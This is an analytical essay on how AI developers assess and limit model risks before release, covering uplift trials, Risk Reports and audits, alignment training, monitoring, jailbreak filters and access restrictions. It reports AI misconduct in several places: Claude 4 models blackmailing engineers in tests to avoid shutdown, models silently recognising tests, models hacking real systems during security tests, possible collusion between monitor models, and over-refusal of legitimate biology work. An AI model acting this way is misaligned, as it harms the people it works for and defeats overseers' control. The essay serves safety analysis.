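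Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help more with the separate steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

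These results don't show that the risk was low. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial also tested novices with four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have benefited more from the same models. On computer-based biology problems, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Laboratory skill may therefore be what holds novices back, but experts disagree about how much it matters.

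Karnofsky describes a developer as being in the grey zone when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that the risk is high. He had once imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for the company to stop before it imposed serious risk on the world, but late enough for the company's warning to persuade governments. He now thinks there may be a vast gap between the point where a company would need to stop and the point where it could persuade governments, and he expects developers to spend a long time in that gap.

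In the grey zone, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Given the same trial results, a developer that has to show its model is safe will add protections or hold the model back, while one that waits for proof of danger will carry on. When in doubt, Anthropic chose caution where that meant adding safeguards. Caution is harder when it means a long delay, and Karnofsky admits that he felt pressure inside the company to find its models below the higher thresholds, which would have required such a delay under its old policy.

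Developers could narrow the grey zone by running a trial with 700 people, which would remove much of the statistical doubt. Such a trial would be expensive for a university but not for a leading AI company. It would not show how many people want to build such weapons, or how skilled they are, which Anthropic lists among its main uncertainties. Results also arrive late. Anthropic had already moved on to Opus 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs.

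The same doubt has since arisen about whether models can help experts as well as novices. In September 2026, WDBO, an American radio station, quoted a report in which Anthropic judged that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic wrote that the evidence for its current models "is no longer certain". Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, noted that this conclusion rested largely on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

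### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI could be much more definite about its model Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general aim.

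Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI then had experts direct Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

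This evidence is stronger than anything available for biological weapons, because the test closely resembles a real attack. A tester can let a model break into a real browser on a machine that OpenAI owns and then report the flaws to the software's makers, but nobody can safely let a novice finish a biological weapon. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because its definition refers to "many" protected systems and *Path to Astra* describes successful attacks on only a few. It chose the more cautious reading, as Anthropic did in 2025.

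Besides rating what Astra can do, OpenAI had to estimate how much risk its safeguards left, which is less certain. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly more than even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, should lower that chance, though *Path to Astra* gives no combined figure. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the rating.

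### Writing the case down

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For each route to harm, the report must describe the evidence and the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic considers both how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because its competitors are dangerous too, its board and the trust that elects most of the directors must also approve.

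The February report rated the risk from known weapons and from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as "very low", and from new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. These ratings are hard to use in a decision because a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and in the worked example a few percentage points could change the right choice. Numbers would be rough guesses, but readers could compare them with other people's guesses and see how much the numbers changed over time.

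A developer could instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Karnofsky prefers Risk Reports because they only have to describe the risk, whatever it is. A developer writing a safety case has to conclude that the system meets a standard, which gives it a motive to stretch the evidence. However, a safety case can fail, whereas a company can honestly describe a danger in a Risk Report and then accept it.

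Both kinds of document depend on the company knowing its own systems. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had rated the risk from known weapons as very low while this gap was open, and readers could not have found the gap by studying the report's argument.

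### Outside checks

The developer pays for its own reports and employs the people who write them, so outside review is the obvious remedy. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's trial misalignment report, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, wrote to prepare for later obligations. In March 2026, METR published a review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, after Anthropic had given it an unredacted copy. In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report.

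In its May review, METR (2026) found several flaws in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The review improved the argument, but it came too late to affect the release because the model had already been on sale for about three months.

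Anthropic has to obtain such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's trust can also ask for one, but it had not done so for the August report, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Karnofsky defended the late deadline by arguing that external review is high-stakes and untried. A company gives a reviewer its secrets and the standing to criticise it in public, and it can hardly answer unreasonable criticism without revealing those secrets. Almost nobody has experience of such reviews, and suitable reviewers are hard to find. He expected that government agencies would not want to comment publicly on individual companies. He hoped that a promise to accept reviews later would push Anthropic to practise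 now and encourage reviewers to prepare. These difficulties are real, but they are mostly risks to the company. The main risk to the public is that a reviewer will be too lenient or arrive too late.

Reviewers are more likely to be lenient when they have financial or personal ties to the company. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. METR is a non-profit that depends on donations, which avoids the problem of a company paying its own reviewer. But Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review it. He also worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies.

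Evaluators who work inside a company, with access to its staff and systems, could catch problems that no document reveals, such as a classifier that isn't running. METR came close to this arrangement in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but METR gave them no editorial control. Such evaluators can examine a model before its release, when their findings can still change the decision to deploy it. They also depend on the company's goodwill, because it can withdraw their access.

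The American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Their agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies will choose and pay these auditors, much as they do their accountants. An auditor with access to records could discover that a company had skipped a test or left a safeguard switched off. Whether it could also object that a test was too easy will depend on the standards it applies. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

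## Choosing safety measures before deployment

A model's remaining risk depends on its safeguards, so a developer has to choose them before it can finish assessing the model. The developer can train the model to behave well, limit and monitor what it does, filter users' requests, and protect the model from theft. In 2022, Karnofsky knew of no single method that would clearly work, and he wanted Magma to try several at once. Time and money are limited, so the developer also has to decide which measures to prioritize.

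### Training a model to behave well

Ideally, a developer would train its model to pursue whatever people would want it to if they fully understood what it was doing. Karnofsky saw no clear way to do this, partly because people don't know what they would want if they understood much more. He suggested that Magma also aim for narrower qualities that are easier to check. An honest model gives straight answers to fairly simple questions, and a corrigible one lets people alter it or shut it down. A legible model helps people follow its reasoning. If someone asked it for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available, it would explain the engineering well enough for a team to build the panel independently. A less legible model might supply unreadable code and detailed factory instructions, and offer only its past successes as a reason to trust them.

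Training for any of these qualities requires accurate feedback, because a model learns to do whatever looks good to the judge. The developer can split a task into pieces small enough to check, or have two models argue for different answers in front of a person. It can also punish hard-to-spot tricks more heavily than other faults, to make up for the ones that judges miss. But even perfect feedback covers only the situations that come up in training, so it leaves open how the model would behave if it gained real power, which is known as the King Lear problem.

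Adversarial training is meant to narrow this gap. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, penalise the misbehaviour, and search again. Karnofsky imagined five rounds, each dealing with the worst 1% of the cases left by the round before. In a sense, this would remove the worst ten-billionth of the model's behaviour. But he did not think the risk of catastrophe would be anywhere near that low, since the model would still encounter situations that no round had covered. A capable model might also learn to recognise the artificial cases, as it may with honeypots.

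In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's good behaviour spreads beyond the cases it was trained on. They wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with no practice at using software tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from their earliest training data, including science fiction about badly behaved machines.

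Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour much less than training it on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values. About 10,000 examples of the first kind lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. Examples with reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

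The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of training on test-like cases. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote its first answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

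Two models can therefore get similar test scores and still differ in how safe they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Training on the test can even leave a developer worse off, because it hides the problem from the test without fixing most of it. A good score is strong evidence of safety only if the developer kept the test separate from the training.

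The effect of a training stage can also depend on earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical final alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

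Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging results, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers could already measure, and Kutasov and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. A developer now has a good chance of reducing a fault if it can measure the fault and has a separate test to check the fix. It has no such test for a fault it has not discovered, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

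### Limiting and watching the model

If a developer cannot be sure of its model's aims, it can try to build one that is less inclined to make long-term plans. Karnofsky suggested training some models to pursue only immediate results, and rewarding others for producing plans that make sense to people, whatever happens when people carry them out. A model rewarded for its plans can gain only by influencing the person who reads them, while one rewarded for results may gain by tampering with anything that affects those results. Such models may be less useful, however. Karnofsky thought they were unlikely to be enough for everything Magma needed to do, and customers might prefer a rival's model that finishes the whole job.

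Karnofsky saw more promise in having AI systems check one another. One model might look for deception in another's work, while a third searched for security holes that either could exploit. A model may be better than a person at catching a similar model, because it can spot the same opportunities to deceive. However, people still have to decide which model to believe when two disagree, and they may not understand the dispute. The models might also collude. One model could ignore another's dangerous plan because it expected the AI systems to reward it after they took over.

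Karnofsky proposed making collusion harder by giving the models different training, information and incentives. The arrangement would not have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile. But he considered it a major open question whether collusion would defeat the whole approach.

A developer could rely less on a model's statements if it could read the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in English and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,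 and found cases where the model's internal states represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. METR was also worried about this possibility. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to check their findings.

Karnofsky advised caution about using such methods in training. If a developer penalised a model whenever its internal states looked dishonest, the model might learn to disguise them. The readings are more likely to be accurate if the developer uses the methods only for testing.

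These methods are becoming more important because developers can learn less from what models write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards more immediately useful work, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Developers can use these methods to investigate a particular suspicion, but not yet to establish everything a model is trying to do.

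Adversarial testing is useful even when the developer doesn't train on the results. Karnofsky suggested that Magma sometimes put 100 times the normal effort into examining a piece of work that had already passed its checks. He also described a way to tempt a model with hidden aims into revealing them. Magma would put the model in a virtual environment that the model could take over, and promise to spend $10 million running the environment whether or not the model took over. Magma would not punish a takeover, so a model that wanted power would have a reason to seize it there. A model that behaved well would be relying on some future AI system to gain power and reward it. A model willing to wait might still behave well, as might one that didn't believe the promise. If the test did reveal a hidden aim, Karnofsky thought Magma should look for better methods and warn others, not just train the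 behaviour away.

### Filters against misuse

Even a well-trained model may give dangerous help to a user who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around its refusals. Anthropic therefore also uses separate filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, used them to generate many artificial examples, and trained one filter on requests and another on answers. To cover a new threat, a developer can change the rules and generate more examples. But the first version needed 23% more computing power, which made it expensive to use, and it blocked 0.38% of real traffic.

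*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs only 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of filters. If that generation still added 23% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%. The new version judges each answer together with the request that led to it. A very simple filter monitors the protected model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate filter. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have blocked 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

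The new filters' savings in cost and false refusals are much clearer than how much harder they are to beat. In about 198,000 attempts, taking some 1,700 hours, paid testers found one serious weakness, a technique that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No technique worked on all eight. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation, in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so the new system looks better. But by a standard calculation, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one even if the new system were no better.

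Human testers may also miss weaknesses that a well-resourced attacker could find. Anthropic has since built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the human testers who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, whereas the human testing had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to improve its filters, but a foreign intelligence service might build something similar to attack them.

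A developer must also choose how strict to make its filters. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its model Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests because it was turning away too many harmless ones, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A filter that blocks only one request in 2,000 overall may still block a large share of a virologist's requests, so developers should also measure false refusals among the people most likely to encounter them.

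Stopping one known attack is also limited evidence that a safety measure works. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter for Fable 5 stopped a particular jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The result mattered commercially because the technique had prompted American export controls, but it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a technique that nobody has tried yet.

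Developers can catch some of what the filters miss by reviewing conversations afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it answered. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. However, if 100 in every million conversations were harmful, the model would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The flags would help developers decide which conversations to investigate, but would be a poor basis for blocking users.

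### Protecting the weights and containing the model

Filters work only on copies of a model that the developer controls. A thief who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run it without filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The other safeguards are therefore less effective if security is weak. Anthropic's Risk Report lists protection of the weights among the company's defences against weapons-related misuse, along with filters, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and rapid responses to new threats.

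The developer also has to contain its own models. Karnofsky advised Magma to avoid giving them unnecessary autonomy and, in some cases, to keep them off the internet during training. He also advised it to look constantly for weaknesses that a misaligned model could exploit, including ways to manipulate staff. Fewer weaknesses would limit the damage such a model could do and might deter it from trying. They would also make training safer, since a model is less likely to learn to cheat if cheating never benefits it.

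Containment can fail for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Developers use several layers of protection so that one can hold if another fails, but in these incidents every layer was missing or inadequate.

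### The most risk reduced for the cost

A developer could spend almost any amount on these measures. In February 2026, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic should seek the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", which includes money, staff time, lost customers and delay. He thought that very burdensome measures with modest benefits would distract a company's safety staff from more important work. Other employees might follow the rules to the letter while ignoring their purpose, and people might turn against safety work in general.

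Karnofsky also wanted a company's public safety goals to be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if it is likely to remain worth pursuing even if circumstances change or the work proves harder than expected. He had previously helped design goals by asking what would make the risk low, and left companies to object if they could not achieve them. He came to think that this worked badly, and compared it to how he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

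His best example of success is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved this without a public goal. Researchers worked on filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the Responsible Scaling Policy called for strong protection. Engineers also had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints, decide which customers should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies selling Claude used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the goal gave them a shared reason to cooperate.

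Even here, Karnofsky was unsure that the result justified all the effort. Moderate protection against a wider range of misuse might have been better. After he wrote, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its weapons filters. The company had achieved an ambitious technical goal but had not met the simpler requirement of switching the filters on everywhere.

Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks fits the criteria better. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's original goal from February 2026, which was to match or exceed the combined results of hundreds of outside testers by January 2027. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do so, and finished in October. The goal was difficult but possible and had a clear test of success, and the system should remain useful for checking new filters.

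Karnofsky thought Anthropic's results on weight security were mixed. Staff disagreed about whether the company's goal included stopping a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time available. If the goal excluded such employees, however, Anthropic could probably have met it without some of its most prominent new controls. The company put much of its effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet but worried that Anthropic had neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

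Anthropic later changed its priorities in this direction. In May 2026, it delayed part of its more experimental security research by four and a half months so that staff could work on broad improvements. At the time, it was also sceptical that it could move its work onto isolated networks within the next year or two. But by October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run some models in them soon. The prototypes were still far from complete protection because it had not built matching physical security. Even so, its view of what was practical had changed within five months, which suggests that a developer should make a small effort to explore goals that seem out of reach before giving up on them.

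Karnofsky gave protection against the most capable foreign states as an example of an unachievable goal. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require it once models became dangerous enough, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar. He cited research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The official goal didn't help staff choose between trying long shots and making gradual improvements.

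This goal was unachievable partly because of how quickly Anthropic planned to develop its models. A company that waited longer would have more time to build its defences. Karnofsky considered this but thought such a long delay would do more harm than good while other developers carried on. Calling the goal unachievable is therefore a judgement about the benefits of waiting as well as about what engineers can do. A developer that calls a measure impossible should explain how much time it has allowed and why it can't allow more.

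### What a cost comparison can miss

Developers have a commercial reason to fix a model that is rude, unreliable or easy to trick, because customers will complain. But a model that would seize power if it could may be an excellent product until it has the chance. A developer may therefore stop at minimal safeguards, which are good enough to sell a model but have not been shown to hold against determined misuse or hidden misalignment. Karnofsky thought that Magma could greatly improve its chances by doing much more work on training, testing and security than a useful product would justify.

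Some safety work also speeds up the development of more dangerous models. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful, and the extra revenue can help pay for its successor. Cheaper filters reduce misuse, but they also remove a reason to delay a release. AI agents that invent ways to make models safer, like those of Chen and colleagues, might also be able to invent ways to make them more capable. Such work can still be worth doing, but a developer should subtract the risk it adds from the risk it removes. Protecting the weights has less of this problem because it does little to make a model more capable.

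Developers who spend effort on one threat also have less for others. A filter for questions about weapons will not stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the developer's research, and the engineers who maintain the filter may otherwise have improved the monitoring of internal systems. Karnofsky's criteria may make this problem worse by favouring threats where progress is easy to measure. For example, Anthropic can count jailbreaks, but any count of models' hidden aims would leave out those it had failed to find.

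The goals that Anthropic published in October 2026 show signs of this bias. They include dated targets for security, policy, investigating attacks and monitoring its own AI development, but none for alignment. Anthropic had retired its alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. Part of that goal was to check a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, which the company stopped doing routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a reasonable decision, and Anthropic's alignment research continues. But Karnofsky thinks a company works harder when it has announced a specific target, and Anthropic now has none for preventing misalignment, one of the two ways a model can cause harm.

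Karnofsky's critics object that a company should not weigh its business against a risk to everyone else. The people making that comparison may own shares in the company, and most of the risk would fall on people who have no say in it. The company also judges for itself whether it has done enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the new policy promises a good argument for Anthropic's decisions, but "They decide what is a good argument."

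Karnofsky replied that he does not value business goals for their own sake. He favours weighing costs because he thinks it will reduce risk more, for the reasons he gave about distraction, empty compliance and backlash. He said the situation might be different with strong public support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as safety required. He also thinks that modest improvements are worth having. Someone who believes that only much stronger measures can prevent a disaster will find this reply unconvincing, since they would expect such improvements to achieve very little.

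His reply is persuasive about how to divide a fixed safety budget, because money spent on a poor measure can't be spent on a better one, but it is weaker on how large the budget should be. A company can rank its options by the risk they remove per dollar, adopt the most cost-effective ones, and still stop long before its model is safe.

### A ranking for an imagined model

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer estimates that a new model has about an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year: 2% through misuse, 3% through misalignment and 3% through theft by a foreign state. The developer is considering three measures.

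A better filter would halve the risk from misuse. Broader alignment training would remove a third of the risk from misalignment, but it would also make the model more useful and bring about its successor sooner, which would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. Protection against state attackers would remove four-fifths of the risk from theft, but the developer would have only a 5% chance of completing it before the planned release.

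| Measure | Risk removed if it works (percentage points) | Chance of success | Expected reduction, less any added risk | Cost | Expected reduction per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter | 1.0 | 80% | 0.80 | $40 million | 0.20 |
| Broader alignment training | 1.0 | 50% | 0.30 | $50 million | 0.06 |
| Protection against state attackers | 2.4 | 5% | 0.12 | $600 million | 0.002 |

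Under Karnofsky's rule, the filter ranks first, alignment training second and protection against states a distant third. The order of the first two depends on the estimated risk from misuse, which the developer may have got badly wrong. If the true risk were below 0.6% instead of 2%, alignment training would rank first. As Anthropic's experience with biological weapons showed, a developer may not be able to tell which figure is closer to the truth even after a large trial.

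Protection against states costs so much that it would rank third even if it were certain to work. But it would then remove more risk than the other two measures could together. A developer willing to delay the model until this protection was ready might reasonably choose it.

If the developer adopts only the filter and the alignment training, the two most cost-effective measures, it can expect to lower the total risk from 8% to 6.9%. The model would still be far too dangerous to release in ordinary circumstances.

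## Limiting who can use the model and for what

The developer in this example can choose a partial release instead of selling the model to everyone or shelving it. It can let fewer people use the model, or let everyone use it for fewer purposes. A developer should consider this before selling a model with minimal safeguards, because a partial release keeps some of the benefits and gives the developer time to improve the protections.

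Restricting access mainly reduces misuse, because theft and misalignment depend much less on who the customers are. With the better filter and the broader alignment training in place, misuse accounts for about 1.2 of the 6.9 percentage points of risk that remain. Even if the developer let only its own staff use the model, and this prevented all misuse, the risk would still be 5.7%.

### The options from narrowest to widest

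| Who can use the model | Risk this mainly lowers | Risk that remains | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only, on isolated systems | Misuse, and damage to the company's working systems | Escape, theft | No revenue and little experience of real work | Yes, if isolation holds |
| Staff, in their daily work | Misuse by outsiders | Sabotage inside the company, theft, faster development of stronger models | No sales, and outsiders learn little | Mostly, but successors built with the model remain |
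| Vetted partners | Misuse by strangers | Malicious insiders, stolen accounts, misalignment | Time spent on vetting, and exclusion of honest users | Mostly, but partners keep what they made |
| Everyone, with dangerous uses blocked | Misuse by people who cannot beat the filters | Jailbreaks, misalignment on a large scale | Refusals of harmless requests | Partly |
| Everyone, with no special blocks | Little, beyond what the model itself refuses | Most misuse, and misalignment on a large scale | Few costs to the developer, many to others | Partly |
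| Anyone who downloads the weights | Dependence on one company | All misuse, with no monitoring | Permanent loss of control | No |

A developer that widens access one step at a time can stop when it finds a problem. But each step reveals only the problems that the users at that step are likely to encounter. Employees may notice that a model deletes files it shouldn't, but few will try to make a weapon with it. Months of staff use without incident are therefore weak evidence about misuse.

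A developer can withdraw a model as long as it runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it. During the suspension, customers who had built products on the models had to manage without them. Withdrawing a model also can't recover what users have already obtained from it, such as attack code, or thousands of answers that a rival could use to train its own model.

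Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, just as a thief could. Suppose a model will be useful to attackers for three years after its release, and someone discovers a dangerous ability in it after six months. A developer that hosts the model could block the ability within days, but if it had published the weights, attackers could keep using the ability for the remaining two and a half years.

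Publishing a model lets independent researchers study its internal states, lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company, and means nobody can cut users off. These are good reasons to publish a model whose abilities are already common, but much weaker reasons to publish one that would give attackers something new. Because publication can't be undone, a developer considering it for such a model needs to be far surer of its risk estimate than a developer that could withdraw access later.

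### One model in two versions

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026 (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

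Anthropic had started more narrowly in April, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a strictly limited group. Its June successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were identical except for the limits on Fable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had decided Mythos 5 posed too great a cybersecurity risk for the public. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control.

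At Fable 5's launch, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 might answer in its place if a user asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be copying Fable 5's abilities into another system. Anthropic planned to tell users when this happened, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a legost.in blog post about the launch. Answering with the older model serves honest users better than a refusal would, and gives malicious users only what that model already offered. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes. This helps it investigate misuse, but some companies will not want a supplier to store confidential work.

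Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Fable is safer only to the extent that its safeguards work. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose a foreseeable risk to national security. The American government evidently took a similar view, since a jailbreak prompted its export controls. The two versions also differ little in their risk of misalignment. If training has given the model a hidden aim, both versions have it, and Fable has many more users.

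### OpenAI's approved defenders

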